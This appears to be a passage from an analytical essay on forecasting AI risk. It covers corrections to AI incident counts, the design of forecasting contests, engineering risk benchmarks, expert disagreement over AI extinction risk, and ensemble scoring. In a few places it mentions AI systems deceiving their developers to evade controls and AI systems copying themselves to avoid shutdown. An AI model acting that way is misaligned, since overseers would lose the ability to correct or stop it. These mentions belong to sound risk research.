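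If the share of incidents that get reported stays the same, it doesn't affect a comparison between two years. This is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers. But the share can change quickly when a subject becomes newsworthy. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, yet have fallen as a share of all AI news. That fall may be because AI has become safer, or because newspapers are printing more about AI companies' products and stock prices.

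### Correcting the counts

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which Sophia Abraham and colleagues published in April 2026, uses methods from disease surveillance to try to separate the three causes. One of its two case studies covers deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. It uses 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, from March 2017 to September 2025.

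The first correction is for delay, because some recent events have not yet reached the database. Abraham and colleagues measured how long earlier reports took to appear. For incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7 per cent appeared within four months. They used these delays to scale up the last four months of the series:

corrected count = recorded count ÷ share of incidents expected to have appeared

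If 80 per cent of incidents should have appeared in the database and it lists 12, the corrected count is 12 divided by 0.8, or 15. Abraham and colleagues capped the corrected count at five times the number listed.

The median delay of one day probably reflects the time until the first news story, since editors can take much longer to create an entry. For example, between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents from 2023 and 2024 involving purported deepfakes of Croatian public figures. A four-month correction cannot account for entries that arrive a year and a half late.

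The second correction divides by exposure, meaning how much people use the technology. For self-driving cars, exposure can be the number of miles driven. Nobody counts the use of deepfake software, so Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can mark projects with a star. They gave each star half as much weight after 24 months. A star shows interest in a program, but not how often anyone runs it. A gang could make thousands of fraudulent videos without adding a star, and commercial services that keep their code private have no stars.

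The third correction is for media attention, which they measured by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They combined it with exposure in a regression:

log(expected count) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected count was 88 per cent higher, but the estimate was also consistent with no effect (p = 0.121). Attention is also hard to separate from harm, because a wave of damaging deepfakes will itself make people search for the word. Correcting for searches may therefore remove part of a real increase.

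Abraham and colleagues treat the gap between observed and expected counts as the remaining risk. However, the expected count already includes a trend over time. If harm per use rose steadily, the trend terms would absorb much of the rise and the remaining risk would look flat.

The choice of exposure measure can also determine the conclusion. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. After the corrections, risk was close to its historical average, because the star-based measure of exposure had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the measure had grown faster than the incidents.

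### Three forecasts of deepfake incidents

For their forecasts, Abraham and colleagues used the counts corrected only for delay, because they wanted numbers of incidents for planning. They gave the same monthly series to three statistical models and forecast 12 months ahead:

| Model | What it assumes | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | The surge settles at a new, higher level | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
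| Prophet | The growth of 2023 to 2025 continues | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
| Gaussian process | The peak has passed and counts fall back | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| Mean of the three | | 9.3 | None given |

ARIMA predicts each month's change from the previous change and the model's latest error. With no new errors to include, the predicted changes shrink towards zero and the forecast levels off. Prophet fits a trend made of straight segments and extends the last one. A Gaussian process assumes that months close together have similar counts, but far beyond the data its forecast returns to a long-run average. Its forecast of 2.6 incidents a month is close to the average of 2.9 for the whole series, which includes about five years with almost no incidents. Abraham and colleagues doubt the Gaussian process's reliability at long range.

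No number lies inside all three intervals, so at least one must miss the actual count. A baseline that assumes no change from the February to September 2025 average would forecast 13.2 incidents a month, which is well above the three-model mean and just outside ARIMA's interval.

Nobody can properly score these forecasts yet. The 12 months ended in September 2026, and by Abraham and colleagues' estimate of delays, the count for that month will not be nearly complete until the end of January 2027. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November 2025 and January 2026. This growth is a poor basis for scoring the forecasts because the new numbers cover every kind of incident and include old events. Atherton's earlier roundup (2026), for example, mentions one from 2020.

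The paper also gives little evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Abraham and colleagues chose their version of ARIMA by how well it fitted past data, with a penalty for complexity, and do not report testing any of the three models on months withheld from them. The data ended in September 2025, but the forecasts were not published until seven months later, when more than half of the forecast period had passed. The organiser of a blind comparison would have asked for a sealed copy of the forecasts in October 2025.

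Abraham and colleagues' other forecast, for self-driving cars, predicted 0.8 incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026. The six months they allow for late reports in this category have also passed, so anyone with a current copy of the database can now check the result. The forecast's interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents. A count cannot be negative, so the model was a poor choice for such small numbers. As with deepfakes, the forecast was not publicly blind, because the paper appeared after the period had ended.

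### Forecasts of all AI incidents

The steepest forecast for the AI Incident Database comes from *AI Incident Forecasting*, which projected that incidents could increase by six to 11 times within five years. It won first place among more than 35 entries in a hackathon, a short competition to build a project.

The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to the database's yearly totals and allowed the growth rate to change in 2021. Its median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90 per cent interval from about 1,250 to 2,500. The six- and 11-fold increases are relative to the team's 2024 total of 215 incidents. Relative to its forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase would be about four- to eightfold. The team also added rules that prevented the model from forecasting a decline.

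Unlike the deepfake forecasts, this one was tested on held-out data. The team predicted the incident counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, each time using only earlier years. The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a baseline that multiplied the average of the previous three years by recent growth. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023. The model did better overall only because of 2024, when it predicted 204 incidents, the baseline predicted 160 and the database listed 215. The team adjusted the width of the intervals until they contained all three results, so the intervals were not independently tested. Three forecasts made one year ahead also provide little evidence about a forecast made five years ahead.

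The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, the first year of the new forecast, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI. The team had predicted 302, even though it already had data for part of the year. Late entries or a different way of counting may explain some of the gap, since Stanford HAI's total for 2024 is 233 instead of the team's 215. Raising the forecast in the same proportion gives 327, which is still 35 too low, so the team predicted rapid growth but underestimated it. More diligent reporting may partly explain the remaining difference, and the team noted that a single person had compiled half of the reports.

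*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) forecasts the OECD monitor's count instead. It applies exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones, to data from January 2018 to October 2024. By 2030, the count exceeds 2,500 incidents and hazards a month in the worst scenario and reaches about 1,000 in the middle one. In the best scenario, strong regulation brings the count down after 2025, potentially below its level at the time.

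The forecasting section reports no test on held-out data. The scenarios also have no probabilities, so a proper scoring rule cannot be applied to them. If the monitor lists 1,500 incidents a month in 2030, that count will fall between two scenarios and won't show whether the method worked.

Published figures from the monitor also disagree. In the series that Cebrian and colleagues used, the count peaked at 844 a month in early 2024. A report in AI News puts the peak at 435, in January 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a recent average above 300. None of these sources explains the difference. One series may include hazards and the other exclude them, or the OECD may have changed how its software groups articles. Until someone resolves this, the newer figures cannot be used to judge which scenario is closest.

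### A working model from conflict research

Researchers who study armed conflict already hold the kind of contest that AI incident forecasting lacks. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has organised two open challenges to forecast deaths in conflict. The death counts are zero for most places in most months, and counts of many types of AI incident are also mostly zero.

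In the first challenge, teams forecast changes in monthly deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. They made separate forecasts for countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres across, and they made predictions for earlier years for which the results were known. A scoring committee independent of the organisers and the teams judged the entries.

One of the scores combined the size of each error with whether the team had predicted the right direction of change. On that score, a baseline that always predicted no change beat every entry. The statistician Johannes Bracher and his colleagues later explained that the score often rewarded teams for moving their forecasts towards zero, whatever they believed. The baseline therefore won partly because of a flaw in the score, and its win does not prove that the teams had no skill.

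The second challenge asked for a probability distribution of the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Its main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which does not have that fault. One baseline used each country's monthly death counts from the last 12 months as its distribution, so a country with deaths in three of those months would get a 25 per cent chance of deaths in any future month.

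The self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied show why such a baseline is useful. The database recorded 75 incidents over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month, with none in 73 of those months. Because more than half of the months had no incidents, zero is the fixed forecast with the smallest average absolute error. Forecasting exactly zero every month gets a CRPS of 0.59. A Poisson distribution with the same average would get about 0.38 if the counts followed that distribution, which they roughly do. If "always zero" were the only baseline, a team could easily beat it just by knowing the historical average.

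VIEWS takes its counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which applies one definition of conflict deaths worldwide and publishes dated versions of its data. An AI contest could copy the design of the VIEWS challenges, but it would also need an equally stable count, which would be hard to find.

### Press reports and mandatory reports

Legally required reports are an alternative to press reports for counting incidents. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their total autonomous miles each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

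The two series had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for late press coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two phase labels matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

Cruise suspended its robotaxi operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Its collisions in the DMV reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same period, self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose because the press was covering the story. A team that correctly foresaw the suspension and predicted fewer incidents would have scored badly on the press-based count.

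The comparison may make press reports look weaker than they are, because the two sources covered different things. The DMV counted collisions in California, many of them too minor to make the news. The AI Incident Database included events elsewhere, as well as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Counts between zero and four also vary little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The evidence is still strong enough to reject the database as a measure of monthly collisions, but not as a record of notable failures.

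From December 2020 to November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, according to the DMV. That gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell slightly over the period, but the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). The rate is rough because the incidents came from several places, while the miles came only from California.

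Few other AI systems have comparable records. The table shows the main legal duties in the European Union and California:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Must the reports be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules for testing self-driving cars | Collisions | 10 days | The DMV's reports are available |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death or a serious breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
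| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

These laws will not soon produce a count that a contest could use. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has to combine the reports made under the two articles or publish them.

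SB 53 already applies, but only to a handful of developers. The incidents it covers include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. New York will adopt the same definition in 2027. Such incidents should be rare, so most counts might be zero even in a complete public record.

Mandatory counts are also biased, because a company may interpret a legal definition narrowly and a new reporting duty can increase reports without any increase in harm. But an organiser can read the definition and the deadline in advance, whereas they can't know how many journalists will be covering AI next year.

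### Rules for an incident question

An organiser who wants to ask about incidents in the meantime can use the press-based databases, with four precautions.

First, the question should name a dated copy of the database, as in the calendar for 2027, because even the counts for past years keep changing (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

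Second, the organiser should wait for late reports before saving that copy. The 2027 calendar allows only one month after the last incidents. This is fair because all the teams know the rule, but it means they are partly forecasting how quickly editors work. Four months would be better for deepfakes, and the wait should be at least six for self-driving cars, because their reports took an average of 170 days to appear. Old copies of the database would be the best guide, because they would show how many entries for a given month arrived after one, four or 12 months.

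Third, the definition has to stay fixed, including the rule for repeated failures and the method of sorting incidents into categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses a language model to label entries in the AI Incident Database. In a pilot study, two experts labelled ten incidents independently, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. MIT now plans to relabel the whole database with a different model and new instructions. The new labels alone could make a forecast of "severe incidents" right or wrong. The organiser can prevent this by naming the model and instructions in advance, or by having two people label the incidents without seeing the forecasts.

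Any question about whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous needs a measure of exposure. This measure should come from a source independent of the teams and cover the same systems and places as the incidents. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible values for exposure or harm differ by more than a factor of 100. An organiser can apply the same limit and ask only for a count of incidents when it is exceeded.

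Under these rules, the organiser might ask teams, "How many deepfake incidents dated 1 January to 30 June 2027 will be in the copy of the AI Incident Database saved on 31 December 2027, using the attached labelling instructions?" To measure risk, teams could forecast the number of collisions per million autonomous miles among cars tested in California. If they also forecast the collisions and the miles separately, the organiser can see whether a team with a good forecast of the rate got both numbers right or made two errors that cancelled out.

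## How far apart are independent teams on risks that cannot yet be checked?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and nobody could score it if it came true. A comparison can still measure how far the teams disagree and whether each team's own forecasts are consistent. It can also score the teams on nearer events that may be signs of the later one.

Consistency is the easiest of these to check. A team that gives extinction a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever the outcome. Asking the same question in two formats is a stricter test. In a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who answered in odds estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Superforecasters work with small probabilities more often, so the format probably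 affects them less, but an organiser should still use the same one for everyone.

Disagreement is harder to interpret, because two teams may differ in what they know or in how they read the question. Engineers have studied such disagreements since the 1980s, because serious accidents at nuclear and chemical plants are also too rare to check most estimates against.

### Engineers who assessed the same plant

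The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, organised a series of exercises in which separate teams analysed the same nuclear safety problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of them, on system reliability, common cause failures, human error and sequences of events. A common cause failure is one event that disables several parts at once. If three backup pumps each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million, but that figure is too low if a flood in the pump room can disable them all. Ten teams analysed common cause failures in the auxiliary water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise, according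 to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

In an early exercise on systems reliability, each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. The teams had allowed for uncertainty in their data, but not for the different choices that another competent team would make. This finding applies to any forecast with an error range.

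That finding comes from *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), which describes a later and larger exercise called ASSURANCE. From 1998 to 2001, seven European teams assessed one ammonia storage plant. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and put questions to the staff. Each team listed the possible accidents, and at a workshop they agreed on eleven to analyse in common. They then separately estimated how often each accident would happen and how far the gas would spread. Finally, they repeated parts of the analysis with shared assumptions to learn why their answers had differed.

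Six teams gave numerical frequencies. For a truck's unloading arm breaking or coming loose, the highest estimate was once in 270 years and the lowest once in about 6.7 million years. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the eleven accidents, before and after the teams adopted shared assumptions:

| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
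| Break in a 4-inch pipe on a distribution line | 6,800 | 44 |
| Major leak from the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the spread in the first round came from mundane choices. One team analysed 10 metres of the feed pipe and another analysed 1,000. Only some teams allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle. Teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database. For the second round, the organisers fixed every pipe at 10 metres and set the hours of use and the number of truck deliveries.

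For seven of the eleven accidents, the highest estimate was then at most 100 times the lowest. For the other four the gap was still more than 200-fold, and for the truck's tank it had grown. Lauridsen and colleagues are therefore a little generous in concluding that the estimates lay mostly within one or two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception. The large gap on the unloading arm came from one team, which split the accident into four causes, found data for only one, and guessed the other three. The guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the gap would have been 40-fold.

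Agreeing on shared assumptions, such as a feed pipe length of 10 metres, also brought the teams' estimates closer together without giving anyone new information about the real pipe. When teams converge after a discussion, an organiser therefore needs to know whether they found the right value for an input or only agreed on one.

Despite these gaps, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh team did not estimate frequencies. It counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident, and ranked accidents that required more failures as less likely. Like most of the others, it ranked a rupture of the refrigerated tank among the least likely accidents, but it disagreed sharply about two other accidents. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely, although the others thought it one of the rarest, and it ranked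 the failure of a ship's unloading arm among the least likely, although four teams thought it the most likely. Its method treated weak and strong safeguards as equal. Teams can therefore agree on a ranking even when their numbers differ widely, but they may not agree if they use different methods.

Estimates of the damage also varied. If a pressurised tank burst, the zone in which the gas could kill at least 1 per cent of people would reach 570 metres according to one team and 3,800 metres according to another, so where a town allowed houses could depend on which team it had hired. For a ship's tank spilling onto water, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The teams did not know how much of the ammonia would evaporate, and their assumptions ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. For the refrigerated tank, the estimates differed mainly because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture"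 differently. Some took it to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold, and one assumed that 40 per cent of the roof would break.

### An exercise with an answer

None of the ASSURANCE teams could be shown to be right, because no accident followed. The International HRA Empirical Study, by contrast, could compare predictions with events. HRA, or human reliability analysis, estimates how likely operators are to make a mistake in an emergency. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, earlier studies in this field mainly compared methods with one another rather than with data.

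*International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes the design and its pilot phase. The organisers wrote accident scenarios and defined the actions crews would have to take. Teams from several organisations received information about the plant and the crews, and each predicted how the crews would perform and which factors would make the task hard. Real nuclear plant crews then faced the accidents in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. The Halden staff interpreted the recordings, and an independent group of experts compared them with the predictions. The pilot used a simple and a complex version of the same accident, a ruptured tube in a steam generator. The full study covered 13 actions, nine in that type of accident and four after a loss of feedwater, which cools the reactor.

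A simulator lets assessors observe outcomes, but usually not rare ones. If 20 crews attempted an action that goes wrong one time in a thousand, there would be a 2 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. A team that predicted one in a thousand and a team that predicted one in a hundred thousand would usually look equally good. So it was important that the assessors also compared the teams' explanations with what had troubled the crews. A team may have named the right difficulty, such as a misleading instrument, even if nobody can test the probability it predicted.

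The study had another problem that any contest between AI risk models would also face. If only one team uses a method, a good result may be due to the method or to the people. In the pilot, two teams used the same method, SPAR-H, so the assessors could partly see how much the analysts affected the results. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a later US study set out to address the limitations of the international one. It had nine teams and assigned two teams to each of several methods.

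### How far apart are forecasts of AI catastrophe?

The AI forecasts come from individuals, not from teams with competing models. In the persuasion tournament of 2022, the median domain expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. This eightfold gap is much smaller than the gap between the engineers' estimates for the ammonia plant. However, the tournament's figures are group medians, which don't show the extreme answers, while the engineers' figures are the highest and lowest of six estimates.

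The groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, and their records so far do not show which group to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because only four of the 38 resolved questions concerned well-known AI tests. Participants' overall scores were also so close that luck may explain much of their ranking, which would hide any real correlation.

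The institute then tried a more intensive exchange, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

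The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 started at 0.10 per cent and ended at 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics' figure. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and had found the concerned group through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The result therefore shows how persistent such a disagreement can be, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is.

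Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

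The groups' forecasts were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues infer that the groups disagree partly about timing. But this question differed in outcome as well as period, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

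The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, collected in May and June, from the expert panel that the institute surveys regularly. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about such an event, although in 2022 they had been far less worried about extinction. The two surveys had different participants, but the contrast suggests that superforecasters do not simply give low numbers for anything bad that AI might do. They may doubt that a serious accident would lead to human extinction.

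The panel also forecast a global catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Participants answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

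| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At most one row of this table can ever be compared with an outcome, since progress cannot be both slow and rapid. The fivefold difference between the rows by 2050 and 2100 therefore shows what experts believe, but no future event will fully test it. The answers do pass a consistency check. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. This is higher than the 10 per cent for AI alone, as it should be, since AI is one of the possible causes.

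### Have separate teams modelled the same AI disaster?

A single probability for 2100 gives critics little to examine. A quantitative risk model breaks the estimate into parts, so two teams can see where they differ. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for building such models, though members of their group led the work on both.

One proposal starts from particular scenarios, such as a criminal gang using an AI system to attack a hospital. The modellers estimate how often such attacks happen and succeed today, and how much damage they do. Experts then look at an AI system's results on relevant tests and judge how far its help would change each number. In its simplest form the calculation is:

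expected damage per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 60 per cent, the attack succeeds 8 per cent of the time, and the expected damage is 2.5 times as high. The experts give ranges, not single numbers, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

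This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the extreme case, an attacker who can manage one step can manage them all, and an attack with five steps that each have a 50 per cent chance of success succeeds 50 per cent of the time instead of 3. Two teams could therefore agree on the probability of every step and still differ sixteenfold on the probability of the whole attack. Estimating the connections is laborious because five quantities have ten pairs and ten quantities have 45.

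The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The network can directly represent that hiding the software is more likely to succeed if writing it succeeded, and it can include the victim's defences. It is meant to estimate the probability that harm exceeds a limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. The standard form also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

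The scenario method seems more useful for finding out which step to defend, and the network for deciding whether a limit has been crossed, so their outputs are hard to compare. Two models could produce the same average damage of $200 million a year, one from a steady stream of small attacks and the other from a rare disaster costing billions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that having several models of AI risk is useful because agreement between models with different assumptions should raise confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter. They add that agreement on which safeguard works best may be more useful than agreement on the amount of damage. The ammonia study supports part of this, since six teams ranked the accidents similarly despite very different numbers, but the seventh team's results suggest that the similarity may come from a shared method. AI risk models also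 have the weakness that many of their inputs are expert judgement, more so than in the chemical plant analyses. Some modellers now use language models in place of the experts, so two teams could easily agree just because they consulted the same language model.

No published study appears to have had separate teams model the same AI scenario. Jackson and colleagues mention the possibility only to note that comparing the results would be a challenge in itself. An organiser could nevertheless repeat ASSURANCE with AI, giving several teams the same description of an invented hospital network, a particular AI system and its test results. Each team would estimate the number of attacks per year, the chance that each step succeeds, the expected damage and the chance of a loss above $100 million. In a second round, the organiser would fix the number of attackers and the state of the hospital's defences.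 If the estimates then converged, the teams had differed mostly in their assumptions about attackers and defences. Any remaining disagreement would be about what the AI system can do, and experiments could address some of it.

### Substitutes for an outcome

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome is not yet known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes dividing highly accurate forecasters at random into teams and asking each team to predict another team's median forecast. The organiser can score the answers within days, even if the question is about 2100. The method assumes that careful forecasters who cannot communicate with the other team will expect it to study the evidence as they do, so their best guess about its median will also be their best guess about the truth.

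The obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for knowing what others think. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5 per cent, but expects the other team to say 0.5 per cent, does best by answering 0.5. If a whole profession shares a mistake, everyone who repeats it will score well. Karger and colleagues accept that the method isn't tied to an objective truth, and that without careful rules forecasters could collude or settle on an easy guess. They would trust the scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict events that can be checked. They also report that the scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least on short-run questions, but those are the questions on which shared mistakes are corrected soonest.

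Reciprocal scoring works especially badly when opinion falls into two camps. Suppose an organiser divided the 22 people in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues into two teams of 11, and that every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. However they were divided, one team would contain at least six sceptics and the other at least six concerned people. One team's median would therefore be a sceptic's forecast, and the other's would be a concerned participant's forecast, possibly a hundred times higher. Each person's score would depend mostly on which team they were in. The method is better suited to encouraging people to work hard on a question than to settling a dispute between schools of thought.

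Early indicators are events in the next few years that should be more likely if the disaster is coming. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of indicators that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. The panel's forecasts of cybercrime could serve as one indicator, and anyone will be able to check them against the losses reported to the FBI. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

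Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure how informative such an indicator is about extinction risk. They asked participants to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about extinction by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer to one of the top questions would close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between their forecasts, or roughly 5 per cent.

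The small size of that effect is not very surprising, because a forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect an indicator to move her estimate in a known direction. Suppose she puts the risk at 20 per cent and sees a 25 per cent chance that testers will find the dangerous ability. If finding it would raise her estimate to 35 per cent, not finding it must lower her estimate to 15, because 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20. If a sceptic also gives the finding a 25 per cent chance, the expected gap between their estimates stays the same, provided that she remains the more worried of the two. An indicator can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely it is. The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about later events, and little about the next few years. Adding more indicators helps less than one might hope, because many would happen together. Rosenberg and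 colleagues did not ask how people would respond to combinations.

Indicators also need exact wording. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The event did not count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had foreseen government intervention would have received no credit.

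The remaining substitute is to break the path to a disaster into steps and test the ones that can be tested. The study of reactor crews did this for one component of nuclear risk, and trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices could do it for AI. This approach is probably the most informative of the three, because it compares some of a team's numbers with measurements. Unlike an overall score, it also shows which numbers the team should correct.

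Its main weakness is that the most important steps may be impossible to test. A trial can show whether novices with an AI system break into a practice network more often, but not how many criminals will try, or whether a damaged society would recover. A model can also omit a path. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that the chosen scenarios may cover only a fraction of the risk, so the total is best read as a minimum. A finer breakdown does not always help, as the team that split the truck accident into four causes discovered. Modellers should ask whether they will have data for the pieces before dividing a step further.

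## Does a combined forecast beat the best single one?

Under squared error, the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than the members' average score. Beating the best member is much harder, and impossible on a single yes-or-no question. An organiser may still prefer the combined forecast, because nobody knows beforehand which team will be best.

### Why the mean beats the average member

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, explain the advantage with a short identity. They were combining neural networks, but the algebra is the same for teams of people. Let pᵢ be team i's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts and y the outcome. A team's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

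pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives:

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y)

The next step is to average this over all the teams. The last term disappears, because the distances of the teams above the mean cancel those of the teams below it. Rearranging the rest gives:

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. Since the spread can't be negative, the mean is at least as good as the average member. Here is the calculation for the three-team example, if the event happens:

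| Team | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.134 |
| Average | 0.567 | 0.270 | 0.082 |

If the event happens, the ensemble's error is 0.270 − 0.082 = 0.188. If it doesn't, the average error is 0.403, the spread is still 0.082 and the ensemble's error is 0.321. Because the spread doesn't depend on the outcome, an organiser can calculate as soon as the forecasts arrive how much lower the ensemble's error will be than its members' average error.

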